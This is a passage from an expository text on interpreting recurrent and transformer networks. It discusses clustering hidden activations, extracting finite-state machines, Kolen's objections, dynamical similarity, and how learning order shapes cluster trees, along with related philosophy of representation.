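where $F_k$ is the network's update when it receives symbol $k$. The network must also start in the region for the machine's starting state, and every point in a region must give the correct output. These conditions are enough for sequences of any length, because each step leaves the network in the region the machine predicts, and the next step starts from there.

The output requirement is essential because a single cluster containing every state satisfies closure, since every transition leads back to it, but predicts nothing. Giving each state its own cluster also satisfies closure but doesn't simplify anything. A useful partition has more than one cluster but fewer clusters than states.

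Closure also shows why a substitution test on the current output is not enough. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* uses the definition from automata theory, in which two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. An analyst can test a cluster for this by swapping one member's vector for another's, feeding the network the same inputs for several more steps, and comparing the outputs at each step. A simpler check uses recorded data to count, for each cluster and next input, how often the members go to the most common next cluster. The worst cases matter as well as the average, because an error at a rare but important transition can spoil every later step. Neither check covers states that the recordings never reached.

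### Elman's trajectories through embedded clauses

The tree from Elman's 1990 network sorted words into categories that don't depend on the sentence, such as noun and verb. But "window" is the object in "the boy broke the window" and the subject in "the window broke". In his 1991 study of nested clauses, Elman wanted to know how a network represents such changing roles.

The new network had 70 hidden units and again predicted the next word. An artificial grammar with 23 vocabulary items produced sentences such as "dog who boys feed sees girl". Each verb has to agree with its subject, so "sees" depends on "dog", four words earlier, even though the plural "boys" comes in between. Some verbs need an object and others can't have one.

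The network learned this well. On new sentences, the cosine between its outputs and the actual probabilities of the next words averaged 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a main verb that agreed with "boys". It did not predict an object for "chases", since "boys" is already its object.

Elman considered clustering useful for showing which states are similar, but objected that it "tends to deemphasize the dynamics involved in processing". A state can matter because of which states the network can reach from it. He therefore ran individual sentences through the trained network, recorded the hidden vector after each word, and plotted these vectors in order along selected principal components. Each plot shows the sentence's trajectory through activation space.

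The second component reflected whether the main subject was singular or plural. The trajectories for "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys" differ slightly at the first noun and come together after the verb, when the subject's number no longer matters. Elman then compared two longer sentences:

- "boy who boys chase chases boy"
- "boys who boys chase chase boy"

Here the trajectories stay apart throughout "who boys chase", although the words are identical, and they meet at the main verb. The two states after "who" are followed by the same two words and then by different verbs, so a cluster containing both would lose the information that the network was carrying forward.

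A plot of the first and eleventh principal components showed how deeply a clause was embedded. A relative clause traced roughly the same path as a main clause, but shifted to the left and slightly down. A clause nested inside the relative clause was shifted again. The eleventh component accounts for less variance than the first ten, so a tree built from overall distances could easily fail to show the shift.

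The representation became unreliable after about three levels. This was a bigger problem for sentences with a clause in the middle, where the main verb has to agree with a distant subject, than for sentences that add clauses at the end. The network also gave successive clauses at the end of a sentence different positions, even when the prediction task didn't require it.

Elman picked the components after inspecting the trajectories, and with 70 components to choose from, a suggestive pattern is easier to find. He reported that the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes a coincidence less likely. But he did not change the activations along a component to see whether the predicted verb changed, and he reported no trajectories from an untrained network. The plots are therefore better evidence that the network carries the information than that it uses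 these particular directions.

### Explanation by points and trajectories

In *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, the philosopher van Gelder (1991) used Elman's plots to illustrate dynamical explanation, a distinct form of scientific explanation. It treats each possible state of a system as a point in a space and explains the system's behaviour by the trajectories through that space. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its displacement and velocity, and an equation determines how they change.

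A network may settle into a certain state because it started in that state's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead there. This also explains the single-unit example, where every activation below 0.5 leads to a resting point close to 0 and every activation above 0.5 leads to one close to 1. A list of which activations are similar doesn't explain why 0.45 and 0.55 move apart.

Van Gelder contrasts explaining a system by its state with explaining it by its interacting parts. A mechanic can remove an engine's carburettor but not its revolutions per minute, because speed is a state of the engine, not a part. He thought that explanation by parts helps little with neural networks, which have many similar units, and that their full equations are usually too unwieldy to help. A few well-chosen pictures of trajectories can still give a sense of how the network behaves.

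Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, argues that dynamical explanations are not always a separate kind of explanation. On his reading, Elman's components reveal a mechanism with three operations, which identify a noun's number, its role, and the type of verb. The hidden layer as a whole performs these operations, rather than any single unit. Zednik also discusses a common worry that laws about observable behaviour only describe it, without showing why the laws hold or when they would fail. A plotted trajectory has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show which weights produce it.

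Whichever philosopher is right, clusters alone are not enough, because both accounts depend on the order of the states. Shea uses clusters in his own theory of what networks represent, but accepts that networks with feedback need something else. For these he proposes attractors (the states or cycles a network settles into) or principal components, so that the description's basic items are processes instead of states.

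### Turning clusters into a finite-state machine

A defender of clustering can reply that the order is easy to put back. The analyst already has the activations in sequence and only has to record which cluster follows which. A typical procedure is:

1. Run many sequences through the network and record the hidden vector after each symbol.
2. Cluster the vectors and treat each cluster as a state.
3. For each cluster and next symbol, record which cluster comes next.
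4. If the members go to different clusters, split the cluster, or keep the most common transition and report the exceptions.
5. Merge any states that no future input could tell apart.
6. Compare the resulting machine with the network on new, longer sequences.

According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and colleagues first proposed the basic approach, and later researchers tried k-means and hierarchical clustering for the second step. When the approach works, it answers much of Elman's objection. The machine shows how each state limits what can follow, and a person can run it by hand.

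#### A network that learned a small grammar

An early study shows both how well clusters can match such a machine and what they can hide. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained networks like Elman's on strings from the Reber grammar, a diagram of numbered nodes joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows and writing down their letters produces a grammatical string. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, so a network can't predict the next letter from the current one alone.

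A network with three hidden units accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings in one test. In another, it accepted the 260 grammatical strings among 130,000 random ones and rejected the rest. Its clusters corresponded to the nodes of the grammar. For example, a string ending in V and one ending in S were in the same cluster if both had reached the final node.

Some three-unit networks, however, represented nodes 1 and 3 almost identically. X or S can follow either node, so the immediate predictions were the same. But an X from node 1 leads to node 3, where the next letter is again X or S, while an X from node 3 leads to a node where the next letter is T or V. These networks could not distinguish the first X in a string from the second. An analyst who groups states by their current predictions also merges the two nodes and misses this difference.

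A network with 15 hidden units also learned to recognise the grammar, but only nodes 4 and 5 had one cluster each. The other nodes each had several clusters, which differed by the arrow that had led to the node. Merging equivalent states, as in step 5, would remove this difference, so the extracted machine can be simpler than the tree and closer to what the two networks have in common.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues then used a grammar in which the last letter had to match the first, with a stretch of other letters in between. After training on 900,000 strings, the network chose the correct last letter 75% of the time. In a second version, the first letter also affected the probabilities of some letters in the middle. A network trained on this version got every last letter right, even on test strings where the middle letters gave no clue to the last one.

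In the cluster tree for this task, states at the same point in the middle section were close together whichever letter had come first. The small difference between the states in each pair preserved information about the first letter. If the analyst cuts the tree so that each position has one cluster, the resulting machine is simple but can't predict the last letter. An ordinary finite-state machine needs two copies of the whole middle section to predict it. The researchers called their networks "graded state machines" because small shifts in a state can preserve the same information without two unrelated sets of states.

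#### Later extraction methods

Later methods rely less on one fixed clustering. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, start with many states and merge compatible ones. They extracted faithful machines from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard set of simple languages made of 0s and 1s. More data improved the results. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, applied an extraction algorithm to a network that predicts words. Their algorithm needs no information about the network's weights or how its units connect.

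*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version in which every distinct hidden vector starts as its own state. Input sequences that lead to the same vector share a state, and all their later transitions are the same. The machine is complete once every transition leads to an existing state. The closure condition holds automatically because the members of each state are identical. In ordinary clustering they are only similar, and *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such extraction methods depend on the hypothesis that states with similar meanings cluster together.

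Another option is to build the discrete states into the network. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, combined a recurrent network with clustering during training. If such a network replaces each state with its cluster's centre before the next step, all states in a cluster continue from the same point, which guarantees closure. But the resulting machine describes that modified network, and an ordinary network trained on the same task might work differently.

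### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued that an extracted machine can be an illusion created by the way an observer divides activation space. Some systems separate nearby states so persistently that no finite division works. One of his examples is the rule

$$x' = 2x \bmod 1$$

which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part of the result. If an observer divides the range into thirds, each third leads to two different thirds. Dividing it into sixths seems more precise, but doubling stretches each sixth over two sixths. The same happens with twelfths, and with any finer division into equal parts. The number of states in the machine grows with the observer's precision, and its transitions never stop looking random.

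Kolen also built a three-unit recurrent network that behaves this way. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, some of the points produced one output and some the other, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region where the network operates. Kolen set the weights himself, so the example shows that a recurrent network can behave this way but not that training usually produces one that does.

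Kolen's second example is a dot on a turning wheel. An observer who notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the left or right gets runs of r's and l's of nearly equal length. Kolen collected such sequences from wheels turning at many speeds and treated them as a language. With two regions, the language requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than any finite-state machine. When the same wheels are divided into three regions, the language requires a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

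This example is a weaker objection to extraction than it first appears. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different run patterns with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite-state machine can handle either set. Only the whole collection of wheels requires the more powerful grammars, and an analyst who extracts a machine from one trained network is not trying to describe such a collection.

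#### What the objection leaves standing

Whether nearby states separate indefinitely depends on the network. In the single-unit example, they separate only around 0.5, so a boundary there gives two closed clusters. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* reports Casey's proof that a network that robustly carries out a finite-state machine's computation must have separate regions for the machine's states. Casey (1996) presents this theory in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* as a basis for understanding extraction methods.

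Casey also argued that recurrent networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations, if they perform any algorithm at all. He later published a *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, because his original proof had a technical error. A regular language is one that a finite-state machine can recognise. Noise limits how many states a network can reliably keep apart, so Kolen's endlessly separating states are a poor way to store information in practice.

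A given network may not work like a finite-state machine. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, show that recurrent networks can learn to predict languages no finite-state machine can handle. A simple case is a language in which any number of a's must be followed by the same number of b's. A finite-state machine needs a separate state for each count, so it must fail at some length. A network's activations can instead move a little along a curve for each a and back for each b, until the network's precision runs out. The obvious way to detect such a network is to test the extracted machine on longer sequences than those used for clustering.

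In a second paper, *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), Kolen gave a two-unit network random weights and ran the Reber strings through it. Even without training, the network's states clustered by the last two letters, because each update squeezes the activation space into a smaller region that depends on the latest input. In this grammar, those two letters determine the node. Kolen concluded that the clusters in such studies don't come from training.

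An untrained network can supply clusters for the analyst to label with nodes, but these clusters are based on recent letters and don't give one cluster for each node. The trained three-unit network grouped states with different recent letters when they led to the same predictions. Nothing would cause the random network to do this. Extracted machines therefore need to be compared with an untrained baseline as much as clusters do.

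These objections matter less if the aim is only to build a working machine. Kolen himself accepts that the network's dynamics may be irrelevant if the engineer discards the network afterwards. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* uses networks in this way to build machines that convert one string into another. The right test is then the machine's own accuracy, even if it doesn't describe the network faithfully.

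### Networks that share dynamics or geometry, but not both

Networks can have similar clusters without having similar dynamics, and vice versa. Suppose a network has six states, evenly spaced around a circle. One version moves to the next state at each step and returns to its starting point after six steps. A second version skips a state each time and returns after three. An analyst who records all six states in each version will get the same distances and the same dendrogram, even though the two versions move through the states differently.

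If we stretch the circle tenfold in one direction and the network visits the states in the original order, its dynamics stay the same, since it still returns to its starting state after six steps. But states on opposite sides of the resulting thin ellipse are now each other's nearest neighbours. A clustering algorithm will pair them, even though the network moves left from one and right from the other, and reaches different clusters at the next step.

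In *Universality and Individuality in Neural Dynamics Across Large Populations of Recurrent Networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks with various architectures on the same few tasks. The geometry of the networks' activations varied considerably with architecture, but the arrangement of fixed points (states that lead to themselves) and the transitions between them were often the same. Comparing only the distances between activations would therefore underestimate how much these networks had in common.

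Dynamical similarity analysis, which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), compares the rules of movement directly. For each network, it combines the activations from several successive steps into longer vectors $v_t$ and fits a matrix $A$ so that $v_{t+1} \approx A v_t$. It then compares the two matrices after the best possible rotation or reflection $C$:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\, \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{\mathsf T} \rVert$$

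A small value means that the networks' states change in similar ways. In the researchers' tests, the method identified recurrent networks with equivalent dynamics when comparisons of geometry did not. The method is approximate, and the fitted matrix can also reflect regularities in the inputs, so comparisons should use the same input sequences for both networks.

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method on networks trained for four kinds of task. More complex tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike but their weights less alike. Similar dynamics therefore suggest similar processing, but they don't show that two networks implement it with the same connections.

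### Transformers: layers and tokens as steps

A transformer has no hidden state that it overwrites after every word. It does have a sequence of layers, and an analyst can treat these as steps in time. In a typical language model, the vector at position $i$ changes from layer $l$ to the next according to

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + U_l\!\left(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

where $U_l$ is the update that layer $l$ computes from this position and the earlier ones. We can therefore plot a trajectory through the layers, or record which cluster in layer 8 leads to which cluster in layer 9. Cross-layer codebooks use the same idea when they group one layer's vectors by how well they help to reconstruct a later layer's.

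The comparison with a recurrent network has limits. Each layer usually has its own weights, so an analyst can't use the transitions from layer 8 to layer 9 to predict those from layer 9 to layer 10. The number of steps is also fixed by the number of layers. An analyst can chart the clusters from layer to layer, but can't run the chart as a single machine that applies the same transition table at every step. Models that reuse a single set of layer weights are an exception.

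Closure is also harder to establish because the next vector at a position depends on the vectors at other positions, so the complete state at a layer consists of the vectors at all positions. Two occurrences of "bank" may be in the same cluster at layer 8 and in different clusters at layer 9 because one has "river" nearby. To find out whether the layer also magnified a small difference between the two "bank" vectors, the analyst has to swap only those vectors and hold the other positions fixed.

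The alternative is to treat tokens as steps. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) does this for encoder-only transformers, which process an entire sequence at once. It constructs an artificial sequence of states and extracts a finite-state machine from it, but describes the transitions as a "simulation" because the model doesn't move from one state to another as each token arrives. Models that generate text do process new tokens in order, but they normally keep vectors from earlier tokens and reuse them, so the state grows with the text.

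*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reports that extracting finite-state machines from transformers has had mixed success, and that it is unclear whether transformers can learn regular languages robustly. A machine that matches a transformer's answers may still be a useful summary of its behaviour. But to show that the machine's states correspond to steps inside the transformer, the analyst would have to alter the activations that supposedly represent a state and check that later outputs change as the machine predicts.

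## What clusters leave out about learning

Two networks with identical clusters can have learned differently and can change differently with more training. Clustering a network's activations repeatedly during training shows the order in which the clusters formed, but explaining that order also requires knowing the learning rule and the training data.

### Identical clusters before different changes

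Backpropagation changes an early weight in proportion to its effect on the output error, and this effect depends on the weights in later layers. So the output weights, which Bullinaria needed to explain how his reading network pronounced "pint", also affect what a network learns next.

Suppose two networks, A and B, each have three input units, one for each of the inputs p, q and r. The input units feed a single hidden unit without an activation function, which feeds one output unit. Both networks have the same input weights, so in both the hidden activations are 0.5 for p, 0.4 for q and 0.9 for r, and the clusters are {p,q} and {r}. But the output weight is 1 in A and 3 in B.

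Now train each network for one step on p. The weight from p's input unit changes by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, v\, e\, x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v$ is the output weight, $e$ is the desired output minus the actual one, and $x$ is the input value. Let $\eta = 0.2$, $e = 0.5$ and $x = 1$ in both networks.

| | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output weight | 1 | 3 |
| Change in p's input weight | 0.10 | 0.30 |
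| New activation for p | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| New distance from p to q | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| New distance from p to r | 0.30 | 0.10 |

For the same output error, the first-layer weight changes three times as much in network B as in network A. As a result, p stays with q in network A but joins r in network B. The analyst couldn't have predicted this from the original activations, because they include neither the output weights nor the errors.

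The clusters don't show how the activations changed earlier in learning either. The activation for p may have risen from 0.1 to 0.5 or fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, and the clusters would be the same.

### Clustering at successive checkpoints

The usual remedy is to save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The analyst runs the same inputs through each checkpoint and clusters the activations from the same layer each time. Public checkpoints make this practical for people who can't train a language model themselves. The developers of OLMo 2 1B released 267, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compares a sample of 30.

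Checkpoints can be unevenly spaced. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints of the Pythia models, 11 of them from the first 512 of 143,000 training steps. An analyst who took one every 10,000 steps would miss any groups that formed and broke up before the second checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead selects checkpoints around changes in accuracy or in the similarity of middle-layer activations.

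A cut height that suits one checkpoint may be wrong for another, because the spread of variance over dimensions can change during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that it changes in three phases, with the same pattern at different depths. If the analyst plots the clusters by reducing each checkpoint to two dimensions separately, a group can also seem to move just because the axes have changed. Fitting one reduction to the vectors from all the checkpoints avoids this.

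### A network that learned about plants and animals

In *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2007), Rogers and McClelland used checkpoint clustering to study how concepts might develop in children. Their network, based on a design by David Rumelhart, learned facts about four plants and four animals. It had one input unit for each item and one for each relation, such as "can" or "has". The item units fed eight representation units. The representation and relation units fed a second hidden layer, which fed output units for attributes. Given "canary" and "can", the network had to turn on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing".

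Each item had its own input unit, so the input coding made a canary no more similar to a robin than to a rose. The researchers stopped training at three points and clustered the activations of the representation units. They used Euclidean distance and replaced each merged pair with its average, a form of centroid linkage.

| Epoch | Cluster tree |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | Almost flat, with weak and random groups |
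| 100 | Plants separate from animals, but oak is grouped with rose instead of pine |
| 150 | The finer groups, such as trees and flowers, have separated too |

The trees show that broad categories separated first, but not why. In Rogers and McClelland's explanation, the network starts with small random weights, which give all items similar representations. What the network learns about the canary therefore also affects its answers about the other animals. All animals can move, so the weight changes for "can move" add up from one animal to the next. Only the canary can sing, so training on the other animals mostly reverses the changes for "can sing".

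The weights after the representation layer then strengthen this effect, as in networks A and B. Once those weights help to predict "can move", errors about movement have more influence on the representation units. For the canary, the measured error signal from properties like "can move" was much stronger than the signal from "can fly" or "can sing" while the representations of plants and animals were separating, and the finer distinctions came later.

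These measurements support the explanation in a way that more cluster trees could not. A tree from every epoch would show when oak stopped being grouped with rose and joined pine, but not the errors that caused the change.

### Saxe and colleagues' theory of the order

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derived the order of learning for networks with one hidden layer and no activation functions. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already shown that these networks can improve rapidly after long plateaus. A network with no hidden layer could compute the same outputs but would learn differently.

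Here is a small dataset adapted from one of theirs:

| Item | Properties |
| --- | --- |
| Canary | grows, moves, flies |
| Salmon | grows, moves, swims |
| Oak | grows, has roots, has bark |
| Rose | grows, has roots, has petals |

If we write this as a table of ones and zeros, singular value decomposition splits it into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$ called its singular value. One pattern contains what all the items share, another separates animals from plants, and the other two separate the members of each pair. The squares of the strengths are 7, 3, 1 and 1, which add up to the 12 ones in the table. The animal–plant pattern is stronger than the finer ones because every property except "grows" helps separate animals from plants, while only "flies" and "swims" separate the canary from the salmon.

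If each pattern starts at a small strength $\varepsilon$ in the network, the time to learn it is approximately

$$t_{\text{deep}} = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{shallow}} = \tau\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\tau$ sets the unit of time, "deep" means with a hidden layer, and "shallow" means without one. The logarithm changes slowly, so the time in the deep network is roughly inversely proportional to the strength. With $\tau = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the times are:

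| Pattern | Strength | Deep network | Shallow network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by all | 2.65 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Animal or plant | 1.73 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Canary or salmon | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Oak or rose | 1.00 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The hidden layer causes this difference because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights. Growth in one speeds up growth in the other, so the network learns strong patterns earlier and weaker ones can't catch up.

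#### What the trees would look like

The theory also gives the hidden activations at every moment. Apart from a rotation, which doesn't affect distances, item $i$'s coordinate for pattern $\alpha$ is

$$h_i^{\alpha}(t) = \sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\; v_i^{\alpha}, \qquad a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha}{1+\left(\frac{s_\alpha}{\varepsilon}-1\right)e^{-2s_\alpha t/\tau}}$$

where $v_i^{\alpha}$ is the item's fixed position in the pattern and $a_\alpha$ is how much of the pattern the network has learned. For the four items, this gives the following distances:

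| Time | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 1.41 | 1.65 |

At each of the last three times, clustering pairs canary with salmon and oak with rose, so comparing only the groups would show no change. But the canary is 2.4 times as far from the oak as from the salmon at time 2.5, and only 1.2 times as far by time 6. The last tree alone makes the animal–plant division look only slightly more important than the others, and doesn't show that this division appeared first. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore keep the merge heights.

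The middle stage also produces a temporary mistake. At time 2.5, the network's output for "salmon flies" is 0.38, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The network has learned that salmon are like canaries, but not yet how they differ. The output later returns to 0.

The sequence of trees describes the order of learning, and the theory explains it. With the theory, we can calculate the order from the training data before training begins and predict what would change it. Without the hidden layer, the network would learn the patterns at about the same time. Saxe and colleagues also constructed data in which a narrower level of categories has the strongest patterns, so a deep network would learn that level first.

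The exact formulas assume small initial weights, gradual learning and roughly uncorrelated inputs. The size of the initial weights also affects the finished tree. In the researchers' simulations, networks that started from small random weights ended with nearly identical similarity structures, while those that started from large ones ended with different structures even though their outputs were the same.

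### Language models during training

Saxe and colleagues' result doesn't automatically apply to language models, which have activation functions and learn from text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derived a similar rule for a simplified model of next-word prediction. In their model, the patterns come from a table of which words can follow which contexts, and the time to learn each pattern is again inversely proportional to its strength. But the derivation uses squared error instead of the usual training objective for language models, and the paper leaves open how transformers fit into it.

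They also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is" followed by a plant's name. It distinguished animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. In a separate test, a model began to separate two common classes by step 13 but still confused two rare ones at step 30. So a model could learn a broad category late if its training text seldom mentions it.

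Broad distinctions seem to be strong in ordinary text. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and found that words closer together in it appear near each other in text more often. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the strongest patterns in these co-occurrence statistics separate broad branches and weaker ones separate finer branches. They found the same arrangement in simple word vectors and in Gemma 2B. They studied only trained models, but if language models also learn stronger patterns sooner, the broad branches should separate first.

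Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, observed broad categories separating before narrow ones in a very small transformer. They trained it on an invented language with categories nested at three levels and saved it every 1,000 steps. In plots of its word vectors, the broadest categories were separate by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The predictions of 100 other models followed the same order on average. At step 15,000, one model ranked all 40 words of the correct broad category first, but among those 40 it mixed words that could come next with words that never did.

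The model had only four numbers to represent each word, which may have delayed its learning of the narrow categories. The predictions are still useful evidence because they don't depend on how the researchers plotted the vectors.

Other studies find learning orders that look different. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports that features in Pythia-1B changed from detecting particular tokens to responding to more abstract properties. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) finds that a text-generating model became coherent over short stretches before long ones. Neither result necessarily contradicts the theory, which predicts that strong patterns are learned first, whether or not they are abstract. A very common token can produce a strong pattern, and a pattern that spans a whole paragraph can be weak. An analyst should measure how strong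 the patterns are in the training data before predicting an order.

Researchers can also cluster the course of learning itself. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits changes in a model's error into parts associated with different directions of weight change, then groups examples whose errors changed in similar ways. Some groups matched grammatical constructions and improved suddenly, although their total error had fallen smoothly. Clustering activations at widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss such a change. But this method describes what happened without explaining the cause.

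### When does a changing pattern begin to represent something?

A sequence of trees also raises a philosophical problem. In *Associative Engines*, the philosopher Andy Clark argued that training can give a network representational abilities it didn't start with. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, took Clark to suggest that a network represents a pattern by its hidden activations. Because these change gradually during training, Stich asked when they begin to represent anything, and whether they do so to a greater degree as accuracy improves. If they do, they differ from the symbols in traditional theories of thought, which either represent something or don't.

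In Rogers and McClelland's network, oak clusters with rose at epoch 100 and with the other trees at epoch 150. We could say that the network began to represent trees when trees and flowers separated into different clusters, or when it began to answer questions about trees correctly, and these could happen at different times. According to the theory of deep linear networks, a network can learn a distinction very quickly compared with the wait before it, so the choice matters less in practice. But the theory doesn't determine which point on the learning curve counts as the beginning.

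Stich's question about misrepresentation is harder to answer. When the network's output for "salmon flies" is 0.38, the network may be misrepresenting salmon, or it may be representing animals in general and not yet salmon. The cluster {canary, salmon} fits both descriptions. To choose between them, we need a theory of what makes an activation pattern represent one thing rather than another. Stich complained that Clark hadn't provided one.

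He also questioned whether the training of such networks tells us anything about children. Stich thought backpropagation was probably nothing like human learning, even if a trained network might end up with abilities like an adult's. This weakens the case for treating the three trees as stages of childhood, but not their value as a record of the network, which did learn by backpropagation.

### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

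Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith pointed out another limit in their 1993 paper *The Cognizer's Innards*. In a passage Dennett quotes in *Learning and Labeling* (1993), they write that a network's knowledge is "in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". The theorist records the activations and clusters them. The network uses the differences between its activations to produce answers, but it has no list of its clusters that it could inspect, compare or apply to another task.

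Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued that children go beyond mastering a skill and later recode it in a form whose parts they can use separately. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, illustrates this with a child who can draw a person and is asked to draw a man who doesn't exist. At one stage the child leaves out a leg, and later she can swap an arm and a leg.

One suggestion was that a system might create such explicit representations by clustering its own activations. Abrahamsen advised caution, because the clusters depend on the algorithm. She also doubted that the child needs a new representation. The child may instead use her existing concept of a leg to find the relevant part of her drawing routine.

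Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had argued that our ability with language results from a deeper ability to recode knowledge. Dennett suggested the reverse, that the ability to recode depends on learning a language. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest for a reason that we understand but the cuckoo doesn't. A child may also repeat "Hot!" near a stove before understanding the word, but the word becomes a familiar object that the child can store, recall and compare with others, and eventually a concept the child can think about.

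#### Does the point still hold?

Standard networks like Rogers and McClelland's don't manipulate their own knowledge, as McClelland (2021) agreed in *Representational Redescription*. He described a partial exception, built by his former student Andrew Lampinen, in which one pattern of activation sets the weights of another network. Another network learned to turn the pattern for winning a game into a pattern for losing it, and could then do the same for new games. But Lampinen set up this process himself, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought that children start it on their own.

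Current language models have the labels Dennett considered essential. A model can write that a canary is a bird, write the question of whether all birds fly, and use its written answer in the next step of its reasoning. So some neural networks can now operate on what they have learned. However, the model may be drawing on what people have written about birds, without access to how its own activations are arranged.

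*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the activations that encode category relations can steer a model's predictions. This is evidence that the model uses these relations, but it doesn't contradict Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, who never denied that networks use their knowledge.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) comes closer to testing access. The researchers inserted a concept into the activations of three language models at one of ten positions, then recorded the activations at the end of the prompt. At one layer in each model (layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and 29 in Gemma-3-12B), the recorded activations formed ten groups, one for each position. One layer earlier, the groups had largely overlapped. Information about where the researchers had altered the model was therefore available near the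 point where the model begins its answer. But the researchers drew these clusters too, and the position of an inserted concept is much simpler than the arrangement of a model's own concepts.

A more direct test would be to have a model group words by how similarly it represents them, then compare its answer with clusters of its own activations and clusters of another model's. If the answer matched its own clusters better wherever the two models differed, that would be evidence that the model has access to its own representations. If it matched both equally well, the model might only be repeating how people usually classify the words.

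## Choosing between a general and a specific description

A full list of a network's weights describes that network completely but fits almost no other. A description of its clusters can fit many networks with different weights, and a record of its output for each input fits even more. An analyst who wants to explain why retrained copies behave alike needs a description that fits all of them, but predicting the effect of damaging one unit requires details that differ between copies.

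### What each description keeps

NETtalk, the spelling-to-sound network, shows how quickly the detail disappears. For the analysis of its 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, the descriptions have these sizes:

| Description | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Weights | 18,629 numbers |
| Average activation vectors | 6,320 numbers |
| Distances between the averages | 3,081 numbers |
| Dendrogram | 78 merges, each with a height |
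| Vowels and consonants | 79 labels |

Once the inputs and the method are fixed, each line of the table follows from the one above. The reverse isn't true, because many sets of weights give the same distances and many sets of distances give the same two groups. So each line is at least as general as the one above it.

The input–output function doesn't fit anywhere on this list, because neither it nor the clusters determine the other. Networks A and B in the learning example had identical clusters, but their outputs for p were 0.5 and 1.5. Braun, Grant and Saxe rearranged the hidden activations of their digit network without changing its answers. An analyst who knows a network's function can therefore still learn something from its clusters, and fewer networks match both the function and the clusters than match the function alone.

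In *Marr's Three Levels*, McClamrock (1991) explains why a general description is useful. We can predict a computer's answer to a sum without knowing anything about semiconductors, and the prediction holds for any machine that adds. But the description is an idealisation, so it has to match the real system closely enough under normal conditions. An adding machine that fails only on astronomically large numbers is still an adder for most purposes, but one that fails on anything above 7 isn't. Clusters are idealisations too. Friedman and colleagues' centroids, for example, were good enough for familiar bracket patterns but not for deeper ones.

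Thornton has a nice way of showing what goes missing. A simulated typhoon isn't wet, but it can keep the feedback that sustains a real one, in which rising warm air releases heat and draws in more air. A simulation of an unstable street market keeps the price swings and loses the weight of the coins. If we replace the simulation with the basic equations of supply and demand, he says, we lose the instability too. Whether a loss matters depends on the question, so it helps to settle the question first:

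| Question | Description it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Do these networks give the same answers? | The input–output function |
| Why do these networks generalise alike? | Clusters or distances they share, and what the inputs in each cluster have in common |
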